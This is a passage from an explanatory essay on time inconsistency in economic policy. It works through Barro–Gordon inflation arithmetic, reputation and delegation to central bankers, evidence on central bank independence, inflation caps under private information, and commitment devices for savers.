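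| | Bank chooses 0% | Bank chooses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Public expects 0%** | 0 | −2 |
| **Public expects 2%** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the public expects (either row), the bank does better by 2 if it chooses 2% inflation. Society does better by 4 if the public expects 0%, whichever rate the bank chooses (either column). The bank controls only its own choice, but the public's forecast depends on what that choice will be.

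The best outcome, a loss of −2, which Barro and Gordon call cheating, cannot happen because people would have to expect 0% inflation from a bank they know will choose 2%. That leaves a loss of 0 if the bank is bound to a rule that people believe, and a loss of 2 if it has discretion. Unemployment is the same in both cases because neither involves a surprise, so discretion adds 2 to society's loss without any benefit.

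A bank suffers the loss of 4 if it keeps inflation down when nobody expects it to. (Barro and Gordon do not list this outcome, but it follows from their formula.) Workers have won raises to cover 2% inflation that doesn't occur, so labor becomes more expensive in real terms and unemployment rises. Given what people expect, 2% is the bank's best choice. Barro writes that the policymaker has to choose high inflation "just to stay even".

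Expected inflation plays the part of x₁ here, and each point of it adds 2 to the loss. Under a believed rule, expected inflation rises by a point for every point of inflation the bank adds. A small rise in π therefore increases the loss by π + 2 per point and reduces it by 2 per point. The net increase is π per point, so the best choice is 0%. The extra 2 is the term that a bank with discretion leaves out, because the public has already formed its expectation.

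Under discretion, the loss can grow when the bank cares more about jobs or when inflation does less harm. Suppose the bank comes to care twice as much about jobs, so that b is 4. It now chooses 4% inflation, and the loss rises from 2 to 8 without anyone gaining a job. Under a rule that people believe, the loss is 0 whatever the value of b. Now suppose that b is still 2 but inflation is only half as harmful, so that the harm is ¼π². The bank again chooses 4%, and the loss is ¼ × 4² = 4, twice the original loss. Milder harm leads to a larger loss because, under discretion, only the harm from inflation restrains the bank.

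The figures depend on an assumed cost of inflation, and Barro and Gordon concede that economists do not have a very convincing explanation of why inflation is so costly. How much actual inflation the model explains is also uncertain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says it explains why many countries could not reduce inflation in the 1970s despite repeated promises to do so. Stokey suggests that well-meant but misguided policy may explain the inflation of those years. In the model, high inflation can persist without anyone making a mistake, but only historical evidence can show whether that happened.

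### Taxing what people have already saved

The same logic applies to taxes. The Royal Swedish Academy gives an example related to one in Fischer's *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (1980). A government must raise a fixed sum by taxing wages and the income from savings. Taxes on wages discourage work, and people who expect a tax on income from savings will save less. The best plan is to use both taxes and set the higher rate on whichever activity responds less to being taxed.

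Once people have saved, however, a tax on their savings can no longer discourage them from saving. A government that wants to spare workers will therefore take all the income from savings before it taxes wages. If it needs more money than that income provides, people foresee a 100% tax on it and save nothing. The government must then raise the whole sum from wages, at a higher rate than in the original plan, which leaves workers worse off too.

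A capital levy is a tax on wealth that people have already built up. Unexpected inflation is one, because it reduces the real value of the money and government bonds that people hold. Barro and Gordon note that the US public debt in 1981 was about $1 trillion, so each extra 1% of surprise inflation would have saved the government about $10 billion. The Federal Reserve raised only $8 billion by creating money that year. A central bank could therefore have a reason to surprise people with inflation even if doing so had no effect on jobs.

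Capital levies also create time inconsistency in the theory of ideal taxes. Barro and Chari, in *Taxation of Capital*, point out that the standard calculation includes the government's future commitments but omits its past ones. The imaginary planner therefore begins by taxing the assets people already have. If the planner repeated the calculation a year later, the savings made in the meantime would count as existing assets, and the new plan would begin with another levy. Kydland and Prescott found a similar problem with investment tax credits. The best rule of the kind they considered depended on the starting conditions, so it was not best to keep following it later.

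### A policymaker without the usual faults

These results arise because nothing makes later policymakers consider how their acts, through people's forecasts, affect decisions made today. When the central bank chooses inflation, for example, it leaves out how people's forecasts of that choice affected their earlier decisions. Kydland and Prescott write that the results are "not due to myopia", since each policymaker considers the effect of a decision on the entire future.

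Nor is the policymaker selfish. Barro and Gordon take the bank's goals from the preferences of a typical member of the public, so when the bank tries to reduce the loss it is trying to do what people want. In the model, an official who cared nothing about jobs would have a b of 0 and would deliver zero inflation without any rule. (Appointing someone a little like this is one substitute for a binding rule.)

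A government and a public that seem to share the same goals can end up with a result that none of them wants. Stokey explains that their interests are less alike than they look. All the households in these models have the same preferences, but each cares about its own payoff, so they do not act as a team. Everyone would gain if everyone could be fooled into expecting 0% inflation, but no individual worker wants to sign a contract on that assumption.

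The bank with discretion, like the teacher who is free to cancel, is predictable but not credible. People expect 2% and get 2% every year, and an announcement of 0% would change nothing. Publishing the bank's formula and all its data would only make people more certain that it would choose 2%.

Discretion does more harm when people forecast the bank's choice more accurately. Suppose expected inflation is always half of actual inflation. With discretion, the bank still chooses 2%, people expect 1%, and the loss is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. If the bank could bind itself in advance, it would do best to choose 1%. People would expect 0.5%, and the loss would be 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. Discretion therefore raises the loss by 0.5, compared with 2 when forecasts are perfect. If expected inflation were only a tenth of actual inflation, discretion would raise the loss by 0.02.

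The argument does not require people to forecast perfectly. Kydland and Prescott say that policy only has to be partly predictable. They also doubt that the public or the policymakers need to understand the economy well. Over time, the two would adjust to each other by trial and error and probably settle on the consistent policy, with its needless inflation.

### When discretion costs nothing

The extra term in Kydland and Prescott's condition is a product, so it is zero if either of its factors is zero, and discretion then does as well as any rule could.

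This problem arises only if other people act first, based on a forecast of what the agent will do. An engineer who sets a dam's gates each day according to the water level loses nothing by not planning ahead, because the rain does not depend on her plans. The order of moves matters as much as the forecasting. If the central bank had to set inflation before anyone agreed on wages, people would see its choice and it could not surprise them. Its loss would then be just ½π², so it would choose 0% inflation even without a rule.

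The other requirement is that the best choice changes after people act. A woman who tells her friends that she will be in a café at noon is asking them to rely on a forecast, but she still wants to be there once they have set out. She never gains by breaking her word, so she doesn't need a commitment device. The government on the flood plain needs one because what it wants to do changes once the houses are built.

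Stokey traces this gap to external effects: the choices people make based on their forecasts also help or harm others. An inventor's work benefits everyone who uses the invention, and a family that builds on the flood plain raises taxes for people who live on high ground. If people's choices affected nobody else, a benevolent government would have no reason to want them to act on a false forecast.

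For inflation, Barro points to distortions that already exist in the economy. Income taxes and some welfare programs can lead people to work less than would be best for society, so extra employment is worth having and b is above 0. Without such distortions, b would be 0 and the bank would choose zero inflation with or without a rule. Barro refers to earlier work by the economist Guillermo Calvo on why models of this kind need an existing distortion. This suggests that a government could also solve the problem by removing the distortion. That would be better where possible, because a rule prevents needless inflation but still leaves too few people in work.

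With both requirements met, a rule the public believes beats discretion by 2 in Barro and Gordon's example. That figure applies to a single round in which nothing unexpected happens. If the bank will face the same public again, concern for its reputation could make it behave better without a rule. Binding itself is also riskier for a bank that may face a war or an oil crisis.

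## Reputation and delegation in place of a binding rule

In the inflation model, a central bank that people trust to deliver 0% inflation gains 2 that year by surprising them with 2%. But the bank faces the same people the next year, and they may no longer trust it. Barro and Gordon worked out how well the fear of losing trust can replace a binding rule.

### Setting the gain against the lost trust

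They assume that people judge the bank by the year just past. If inflation then matched what people expected, they believe the bank's announcement for this year. If it didn't, they expect 2%, which is what a bank with discretion would choose. Once the bank has delivered that 2%, inflation has matched expectations again, and people go back to believing announcements. A breach therefore costs the bank one year of distrust, however large the breach. (A bank that repented and delivered 0% during that year would surprise people again, and so earn itself another year of distrust.)

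Barro and Gordon call the gain of 2 from breaking a promise of 0% the temptation. In the year of distrust that follows, the bank suffers the loss of 2 that comes with discretion instead of a loss of 0. If the discount factor δ from one year to the next is 0.9, that loss is equivalent to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 today, which they call the enforcement. The enforcement is smaller than the temptation, so the bank would cheat, and people who can do the same arithmetic won't believe a promise of 0% in the first place.

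A less ambitious promise can survive. Suppose the bank promises inflation of π∗. If it keeps its word, its loss is ½π∗². If it cheats, it chooses inflation of b, as before, and its loss is ½b² − b(b − π∗). The difference between the two is the temptation:

½(b − π∗)².

After cheating, the bank loses ½b² next year when it would have lost ½π∗², so the enforcement is

δ × ½(b² − π∗²).

People will believe the promise if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation. Since b² − π∗² equals (b − π∗)(b + π∗), we can divide both sides by ½(b − π∗), which leaves b − π∗ ≤ δ(b + π∗). The lowest inflation that satisfies this is

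π∗ = b(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

With b at 2 and δ at 0.9, π∗ is 0.2/1.9, or about 0.105%. People can believe a promise of 0.105% inflation but not 0%, because the first small amount of inflation does almost no harm but reduces the bank's temptation to inflate further at a rate of 2 per point. The bank loses about 0.006 a year, against 2 under discretion, so a patient bank gets nearly everything a rule would give it. A bank with a δ of 0.5 can sustain only 0.67%, at a loss of 0.22 a year. With a δ of 0, the bank gives no weight to next year and inflation returns to 2%.

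### Where reputation gives way

Suppose everyone knows that the bank will close in ten years. In the tenth year it has no future trust to lose, so it will choose 2%, and people will expect that whatever it has done before. Cheating in the ninth year therefore won't change what people expect in the tenth, so the bank will choose 2% in the ninth year too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so reputation never restrains the bank.

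An uncertain end date does less damage than a known one. Barro and Gordon treat the chance that the relationship will end as a lower δ. If there is a 30% chance each year that this year is the last, a δ of 0.9 falls to 0.63, and the lowest believable inflation rises from 0.105% to 0.45%. Reputation can still work with a known end date if people are unsure what the official wants, as David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed at about the same time. An official who would like to inflate can then gain by pretending to be one who wouldn't, at least until the end is near. Barro and Gordon did not pursue this idea because they had "nothing interesting to say" about why officials' tastes might differ.

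The public also has to be able to tell when the bank has cheated. Inflation depends partly on oil prices and other things that no central bank controls. If people can't separate the effects of these from the effects of the bank's own acts, the best they can do is withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes some limit. An honest bank will then sometimes lose its reputation through bad luck. Longer periods of distrust deter cheating better but do more harm when the bank has done nothing wrong. Stokey concludes that a bank choosing between a fixed exchange rate and a fixed rate of money growth will lose its reputation less often if it picks the one the public can monitor more easily.

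Finally, the single year of distrust was an assumption. If people withheld their trust for two years, the enforcement behind a promise of 0% would be 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42. This exceeds the temptation of 2, so they could believe 0%. If they forgave the bank at once, it would face no penalty for breaking a promise, and they could believe only 2%. Even with exactly one year of distrust, every promise between 0.105% and 2% would hold. Barro and Gordon assume that the bank announces the best of these at the start and that the public accepts it. They admit that they have no satisfactory way of saying how long a loss of reputation will last. The bank cannot decide this either, because millions of people would have to share the same habit of distrust.

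### Handing the decision to someone else

A government whose impatience weakens its reputation can delegate the decision to someone more patient. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, argues that timing makes impatience especially harmful here. When a central bank loosens policy, output and employment start to rise within two or three months, but upward pressure on inflation takes a year or two to appear. A politician with an election in six months therefore gets the benefit before the vote and the cost after it. If such a politician has a δ of 0.5 and an official with a long, secure term has a δ of 0.9, delegating the decision to the official reduces the lowest believable inflation rate from 0.67% to 0.105%.

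The government can also choose a delegate with different aims, or pay the delegate differently. These two designs give different results only if conditions vary from year to year. So let b, the value of each point of surprise inflation, be 1 in good years and 3 in bad ones, since Barro and Gordon expect b to rise in recessions and wars. Good and bad years are equally likely, and workers agree on wages before anyone knows which is coming. A bank with discretion chooses 1% inflation in good years and 3% in bad ones, people expect the average of 2%, and society's average loss is 1.5. A bank bound to deliver 0% every year cuts the average loss to 0 but gives employment no extra help in a bad year.

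Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. For example, a banker who gives the harm from inflation five times its normal weight chooses 0.2% inflation in good years and 0.6% in bad ones. Society's average loss, by its own measure, is then −0.1. This is better than 0% inflation every year because she still supports employment a little when jobs matter most. Five is the best weight with these figures, because a stricter banker would support employment too little and a milder one would allow too much inflation.

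Rogoff's general result is similar. The ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight, and appointing her makes employment vary too much when the economy suffers large shocks. If b were 0 in good years and 4 in bad ones, the best banker would give inflation only twice its normal weight. Appointing such a banker also has a political drawback. In the Mercatus Center's *Carola Binder on Political Pressure and the Twin Deficits of Central Banking*, Binder, an economist, draws on Rogoff to argue that central banks are unpopular by design.

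Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed changing the banker's pay instead of her aims. Suppose she shares society's aims but loses 2 in pay for every point of inflation. She then chooses inflation of b − 2, which is −1% in good years and 1% in bad ones. People expect 0% on average, and society's average loss is −0.5, the lowest that any rule could achieve. Each point of inflation does an average harm of 2 through people's earlier expectations. A banker with discretion ignores this harm, so the contract charges her for it.

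| Arrangement | Inflation in good years | Inflation in bad years | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 0% every year | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative banker (weight of 5) | 0.2% | 0.6% | −0.1 |
| Reputation (δ of 0.9) | −0.9% | 1.1% | −0.49 |
| Contract (penalty of 2) | −1% | 1% | −0.5 |

Falling prices in good years put people out of work, but Barro and Gordon, who found the same pattern, describe them as an investment. By accepting unexpectedly low inflation when it does little harm, the bank keeps average expected inflation at zero, so that 1% inflation in a bad year is a welcome surprise.

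Reputation does almost as well as the contract in this table, but only if people can check afterwards whether the year really was bad. Otherwise the central bank could call every year bad. The contract needs no such check because it depends only on measured inflation, and Walsh found that it works even when the central bank has information that nobody else has.

Chortareas and Miller (2000), however, showed in *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets* that if the government cares what the contract costs, the best contract for it leaves some of the excess inflation in place. Real examples are also scarce. Walsh, in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability as the Sole Objective of Monetary Policy* (1995), thought that New Zealand's arrangement came closest, with clear procedures for setting short-run targets and holding the central bank to account,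 but that nothing had yet really tested it.

### Who can dismiss the delegate

The contract removes the banker's temptation but not the government's. Once workers have agreed on wages, the government could waive the penalty or replace the banker with a more obliging one. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected on these grounds that such contracts do not overcome the motive to cheat but "merely relocate it". If nobody can make an absolute commitment, the government and the bank together cannot make one either.

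This argument is logically hard to fault, but it matters who faces the temptation. Surprise inflation works only if it arrives before people can adjust their wages and prices. A central bank can change its policy in an afternoon, whereas a legislature must hold public hearings and votes to change the bank's mandate. If that takes longer than renegotiating wages, the surprise is gone before the government can use it, so in the model the government has no reason to try.

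*Institutions for Monetary Stability* proposes a two-tier structure that puts politicians one step further from the central bank's decisions by having them choose a board of trustees for the bank. A determined government could replace the trustees as well, but that would take more time and be hard to do quietly.

Delegation is therefore a commitment device that makes an option less attractive without removing it. How well it binds depends on how hard it is to dismiss the delegate or rewrite her instructions, and on whether the public would notice in time.

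### Declining to cheat

The other fallacy McCallum attacked was the assumption that a central bank without a commitment device must behave as the model predicts. He argued that average inflation is separate from the response to good and bad years, so a bank can correct the first without giving up the second. In the example, an ordinary bank can simply choose b − 2 each year, as the contract would have it do.

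*What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn't* (Blinder, 2019) offers historical support. Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), notes that Kydland and Prescott published their warning just before the United States and Britain forced inflation down at great economic cost. Paul Volcker, who became Fed chairman in 1979, and Margaret Thatcher, whose government still controlled the Bank of England, resisted the temptation and had probably never heard of time inconsistency. Blinder credits tough-minded discretion, not rules or any commitment device that academics had discussed. He adds that nobody told him of any policy rule during his own time at the Fed, from 1994 to 1996.

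From 1979 to 1982, the Fed under Paul Volcker claimed to be controlling the growth of the money supply and letting interest rates move freely. In his memoir, which Blinder quotes, Volcker wrote that this imposed a discipline the Fed had lacked, and that "we were 'lashed to the mast'" in pursuit of stable prices. Blinder calls the policy an unusual commitment device, but Volcker could undo it himself, and he did in 1982, when inflation was falling. The Fed kept its reputation for fighting inflation, so by then people evidently trusted something other than the device.

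To trust a bank that could cheat but chooses not to, people would have to believe that it differs from the bank in the model. It may not want to push unemployment below the natural rate, so that b is 0. It may care enough about the future for reputation to restrain it. Or it may stick to a plan because it has adopted one, as in what philosophers call resolute choice.

In *Misconceptions Regarding Rules vs. Discretion for Monetary Policy*, McCallum (2003) describes something close to the last. The bank treats policy as one continuing process instead of a series of separate decisions. It adopts a plan for responding to economic conditions and revises the plan when it learns more about the economy. But it must choose each version without regard to that day's conditions, or revision would become a way of cheating. McCallum thinks a bank that does this consistently may not have to explain itself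 in much detail, because people will come to understand how it acts.

People may take some time to trust the bank, since a bank that will never cheat looks just like one that is waiting for a better moment. Suppose people expect 2% inflation, the bank delivers 0% from now on, and they need two years to believe it will continue. The loss in each of those years is 4, compared with 2 if the bank had given in. From the third year on, the loss is 0 instead of 2. With a δ of 0.9, the extra loss in the first two years is 3.8 in today's terms and the later gains are worth 16.2, so persisting is worthwhile. With a δ of 0.5, the extra loss is 3 and the later gains are worth only 1. Volcker's Fed accepted losses of this kind, and US unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982.

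This makes "just do it" reasonable advice to a patient bank, but it doesn't replace the other methods. The public still needs reason to believe that the bank is patient, and a record of keeping promises is one of the few things that can provide it. Private-sector economists seem to agree. In the survey reported in *Credibility and Transparency of Central Banks* (2004), they named a history of honesty and a high level of independence as the best ways for a central bank to earn credibility. Blinder's similar, earlier survey of central bankers gave much the same result.

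### Independence and inflation

If delegation works, countries with more independent central banks should have lower inflation. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those whose central banks were under political control tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but political control made little difference to the level or variability of growth and unemployment. In Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook version of their chart, average inflation from 1955 to 1988 clearly falls as independence rises.

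Researchers mostly measure a central bank's independence by scoring its legal charter. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) describes one index with eight yes-or-no questions on political independence, such as whether the governor serves for more than five years and whether the government must approve monetary policy. Germany's central bank scored 6 and the Fed scored 5. Several indices ranked the German and Swiss central banks as the most independent, and the review's inflation figures show why people found the link between independence and low inflation persuasive.

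| Average yearly inflation | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Switzerland | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| United States | 2.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Japan | 5.4% | 9.1% | 2.5% | −0.4% |
| New Zealand | 3.2% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| Greece | 2.0% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 3.4% |
| Average of 18 countries | 3.5% | 9.7% | 8.1% | 2.2% |

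Germany and Switzerland kept inflation to about half the average in the 1970s, when the same oil shocks hit everyone. The pattern is less clear in the other decades. Greece had lower inflation than either of them in the 1960s, but most countries then had fixed exchange rates, which limited what any central bank could do, and critics of these studies object to combining those years with later ones. Japan had lower inflation than Germany in the 1980s, although its central bank gained legal independence only in 1998.

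A more basic doubt is whether central bank independence causes low inflation at all. A country whose voters hate inflation may create an independent central bank, but it might have kept inflation low without one. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries got both independent central banks and low inflation where the financial sector opposed inflation effectively. He also found that countries with independent central banks lost at least as many jobs and as much output when they reduced inflation as other countries did. The theory predicts smaller losses under independence, because people who believe a bank's promise to reduce inflation should lower their wage demands in advance.

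Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron's *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997) compared a wider set of countries and controlled for other differences between them. It found that central bank independence explained little of the variation in inflation, and that openness to trade and the government's need for revenue mattered more. A Cato Institute article on central bank independence reports a related argument that in recent decades technology and globalization held prices down and central banks took too much of the credit.

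According to the Congressional Research Service, the link between charter scores and low inflation comes mainly from whether a bank can refuse to finance the government's deficits. Insulating the bank's board from politics had a negligible effect. So independence may work chiefly by stopping governments from printing money to pay their bills. That is a real commitment, but it has little to do with a well-meaning bank tempted to create jobs.

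Peter Ireland (1999) tested the jobs story more directly in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation in the United States?* In Barro and Gordon's theory, a higher natural rate of unemployment makes surprise inflation more attractive, so inflation and unemployment should rise and fall together over the long run. Ireland found that US data from 1960 to 1997 fit this prediction, though the theory did not fully account for shorter-run movements. The result makes the theory a serious candidate but doesn't rule out other explanations for why both rose in the 1970s and fell later, such as the mistaken policies that Stokey blames for the inflation of those years.

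### Inflation targets and the surge of 2021–23

By the 2000s, many independent central banks had adopted inflation targeting, which means announcing a numerical goal, usually about 2%, and answering for the results. The Fed's policy committee reached a consensus on 2% in 1996, but Blinder recounts that its chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned members to keep the figure secret. The Fed did not publish a 2% target until 2012.

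Then consumer price inflation reached 9.1% in the United States in June 2022, and 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain that October. All three had independent central banks with 2% targets. People mostly kept believing in those targets, although the simplest version of the reputation model predicts that they would have stopped. Surveys and bond prices in the United States continued to imply inflation of roughly 2 to 3% over the longer run, and by December 2023 US inflation had fallen to 3.4%, with unemployment at only 3.7%.

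Compared with Volcker's experience, this looks like the benefit of a good reputation. But it could also have happened because pandemic shortages and high energy prices caused much of the surge and then faded by themselves. The public could not easily tell how much of the inflation was the banks' fault, which may be why it forgave them.

High inflation also tempts a central bank to raise its target to avoid the economic harm of bringing inflation back down to the old one. *Time consistency*, a collection of commentary from the website Money and Banking, warns that if people come to expect this, no target will keep their expectations stable. It recommends that the Fed promise not to change its target without the explicit support of both Congress and the president, ideally in a law. Blinder thinks that central banks starting afresh would choose 3% or 4%, because very low inflation leaves them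 little room to cut interest rates in a slump, but that they keep to 2% because they believe abandoning it now would damage their credibility.

### Political pressure on the Federal Reserve

One index in the Congressional Research Service's 2007 review ranked the Fed fifth of 21 central banks in advanced economies. The Fed lost marks for weaknesses that included the chairman's short term and the president's power to dismiss him as chairman. The review said that several of these weaknesses existed in law but were unlikely ever to matter in practice.

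The law lets a president remove a Fed governor only "for cause", and no president had tried to do so before August 2025. That month Donald Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates for months, announced that he was removing Lisa Cook over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications. She denied wrongdoing and sued. Courts left her in office while the case continued, and the Supreme Court heard it in January 2026. The same month, the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, said that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates.

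These events support McCallum's point about relocation. The Fed's freedom to resist a president depended on what judges would accept as cause for dismissal. That gives the Fed some protection, because judges gain nothing from surprise inflation and lawsuits are slow and public. But pressure can work without a dismissal if officials start to weigh the risk of prosecution when they set interest rates. A president can also wait for terms to end. The chairman's lasts four years, after which the president may be able to appoint someone more obliging without breaking any rule.

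## How much flexibility a commitment should leave

A central bank that has bound itself to 0% inflation has to deliver 0% in a war or an oil crisis too. To see what this costs, let the benefit of surprise inflation vary. In the earlier model each point of surprise was worth b. Now let it be worth b + ε, where ε is a shock that averages 0 and has variance σ², so that σ is roughly the size of a typical shock. Society's loss is

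½π² − (b + ε)(π − πᵉ).

People agree on wages before the shock arrives, and the bank chooses inflation after it.

A bank with discretion sets π = b + ε. People expect inflation of b because the shocks average 0, so the surprise is ε. The loss is then ½(b + ε)² − (b + ε)ε, which simplifies to ½b² − ½ε². The average loss is ½b² − ½σ², where the first term is the harm from needless inflation and the second is the gain from responding to shocks.

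If the bank must deliver 0% every year, people expect 0% and the loss is always 0.

A contingent rule could instead require the bank to set π = ε. The bank would respond to shocks exactly as it does under discretion, but inflation would be lower by b every year. People would expect 0% inflation, and the loss would be −½ε² − bε, or −½σ² on average.

With b at 2, society's average loss is as follows (the small shocks match the good and bad years of the earlier example):

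| | Small shocks (σ = 1) | Large shocks (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 0% every year | 0 | 0 |
| Contingent rule | −0.5 | −4.5 |

The fixed rule does worse than discretion once σ² exceeds b². The contingent rule beats discretion by ½b², which is 2 here, however large the shocks are. So time inconsistency is an argument for a binding rule, but not necessarily for a fixed one.

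The gold standard worked partly as a contingent rule. Governments tended to leave it during wars, when they most needed the revenue that surprise inflation brings. Barro argues that leaving did not necessarily break the rules, and that the later return to gold at the old price was probably important in enforcing them.

### Exceptions that nobody can check

A contingent rule is hard to enforce if only the bank sees the shock. Suppose the shock is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the rule requires the bank to set inflation at 1% or −1% to match. People expect 0%. When the shock is −1, the bank's loss is 1.5 if it obeys and −0.5 if it claims the shock was 1 and sets inflation at 1%. It gains 2 by lying, so it will report a shock of 1 every year. People can work this out, so they expect 1% every year, and society's loss is always 0.5. A rule with no exceptions would have kept the loss at 0.

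Barro warns that outsiders easily confuse a justified exception with cheating, and that a policymaker will be inclined to blame high inflation on some emergency. He would limit exceptions to well-defined events that people can see for themselves, such as major wars, even though this rules out some useful responses to other events.

*Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1984) starts from a dispute over why the money supply has grown faster than the Fed planned. The Fed says that people want to hold more money and that it is meeting this demand to keep prices stable. Its critics say that it is creating inflation to raise employment. They can't settle the dispute because the Fed's forecast of money demand is private.

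Even the eventual figures may not show whether a central bank was honest about its forecast. *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) uses a version of Canzoneri's model in which inflation is the growth of the money supply minus the growth of the demand for money. Suppose supply grows by 3%, demand grows by 1% and inflation is 2%. These figures could come from an honest bank that had forecast 3% growth in demand or a dishonest bank that had forecast 1%.

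The bank could publish its forecast, but it could also distort it. Oh and Garfinkel conclude that even a bank that dislikes secrecy can't reveal its forecast both precisely and credibly, though a vague announcement may reveal part of it. *Optimal Forward Guidance in Monetary Policy* reports that the Fed policy committee's projections for US inflation and growth differ systematically from those of professional forecasters. The committee may be trying to influence expectations, but it may also know more than the forecasters. The paper argues only that central banks have an incentive to mislead, not that they do.

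### A cap on inflation

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) proved in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* that, in a wide range of cases, the best arrangement for a central bank with private information is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any inflation rate below it. Canzoneri had expected the best arrangement to be more complicated, because the bank's freedom in a given year could depend on everything it had claimed before.

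If ε in the large-shock example is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5.2 and 5.2, σ is about 3. With b at 2, the best cap is then 3.2%. The bank sets inflation at 2 + ε when the shock is below 1.2, and at 3.2% in the remaining years, nearly four in ten. The cap lowers average inflation from 2% to about 1.2% and society's average loss from −2.5 to −3.0. The contingent rule would lower the loss to −4.5, but no arrangement that relies on what the bank says can do better than the cap.

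The 3.2% cap equals the average shock in the years when it binds. In those years the shock is between 1.2 and 5.2, and the contingent rule would set inflation equal to the shock, so the cap is too tight in some years and too loose in others, but right on average. A floor on inflation would add nothing, because the bank always wants more inflation than the contingent rule would allow.

Trusting the bank less after each claimed emergency could discourage false claims. But the central bank in this model wants what society wants, so any punishment that hurts the bank also hurts society. In an ordinary contract, by contrast, a fine that one party pays is income for the other. Athey and colleagues show that punishing the bank this way does more harm than good if the probabilities of different shocks vary smoothly enough, a requirement they call the monotone hazard condition. They also give examples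 that violate it, in which the bank's past claims should affect what it may do next.

The cap should be tighter when the temptation is stronger. With the shocks in this example, the best cap is 5.2 − b, so it is 4.2% if b is 1 and 2.2% if b is 3. Once b reaches 5.2, the best cap is 0% and the bank has no discretion. With the small shocks, which on the same assumptions range only from −1.7 to 1.7, a b of 2 is already large enough that the bank should deliver 0%. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) reaches a similar conclusion about delegation, that the central bank should be more independent when the benefits of surprise inflation are greater.

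Athey and colleagues also draw a conclusion that central bankers may not like. If a central bank knows nothing that the public doesn't, it should have no discretion outside rare emergencies, because society could write the best response to each situation into the rule. They ask why monetary policy should differ from environmental policy, where legislation leaves the regulator only limited discretion. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants wide discretion for a bank with no special knowledge. It does assume that people can list the relevant situations in advance, which is often hard even when everyone will recognize them once they occur. (Legislators sometimes leave a law vague for this reason.)

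### A minimum level of saving

A person saving for old age has much the same problem as the central bank. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a saver who will be tempted to overspend but will also learn new information before she spends, such as how urgently she needs the money. Her earlier self would like her to respond to the need and ignore the temptation, but nobody else can tell which of them is behind her spending.

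Under a fairly mild condition, the best commitment again limits her in only one direction, requiring her to save some minimum amount but leaving her free to save more.

Suppose she has 100 to divide between now and later, her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what she spends, and β is 0.8. Let her present need, θ, be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, where 1 means that her earlier self would divide the money equally. The earlier self wants her to spend 100θ/(θ + 1) now, but when the time comes she will want to spend 100θ/(θ + 0.8). The best minimum for her savings is then 44.4, which binds only if her need is above 1. Her earlier self would have chosen to save that amount for a need of 1.25, the average of the needs between 1 and 1.5, so the minimum, like the inflation cap, is right on average when it binds.

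Amador and colleagues explain why the limit should apply at the top of the range. If her need is 1.3, she wants to spend what her earlier self would approve only for a need of 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6. Her need can never be that great, so no possible need could justify that spending, and flexibility has no value there. At slightly lower needs, flexibility has some value but less than commitment does, so the best minimum starts to bind at a need of 1 instead of 1.2.

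The condition is that the likelihood of a need must not fall too quickly as the need grows. With β at 0.8, the condition holds if a need 1% greater is never more than about 6% less likely. If the condition fails, the best arrangement still includes a minimum, but a more complicated rule, such as one that also forbids certain amounts above it, will do better than a minimum alone.

The saver can set the minimum herself by putting 44.4 in an account that is locked until later and pays the same interest as her other savings. The locked accounts at the rural bank in the Philippines worked this way. If an outsider could verify her need, a contract could allow the right amount of spending in every case, and no temptation would remain. The Philippine bank did this in part by making exceptions for documented emergencies.

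### Exceptions that cost something

A cap works badly in a rare catastrophe because it restricts policy most when the shock is largest. In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed an escape clause with a penalty for using it. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, as Rogoff had suggested, but can dismiss her if it accepts the penalty. In most years dismissing her isn't worth the penalty, so she can keep inflation low. After an extreme shock it would be worth it, and because she knows this, she gives the economy the help it needs.

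A simpler version shows how the penalty for breaking a rule separates good reasons from bad ones. Suppose a bank must deliver 0% inflation and incurs a penalty of 5 if it breaks that rule. Each point of surprise inflation is worth 2 in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis, which happens one year in twenty. Whatever people expect, breaking the rule gains the bank ½ × 2² = 2 in an ordinary year and ½ × 10² = 50 in a crisis, before the penalty. So it breaks the rule only in a crisis, and nobody has to check whether the crisis is real.

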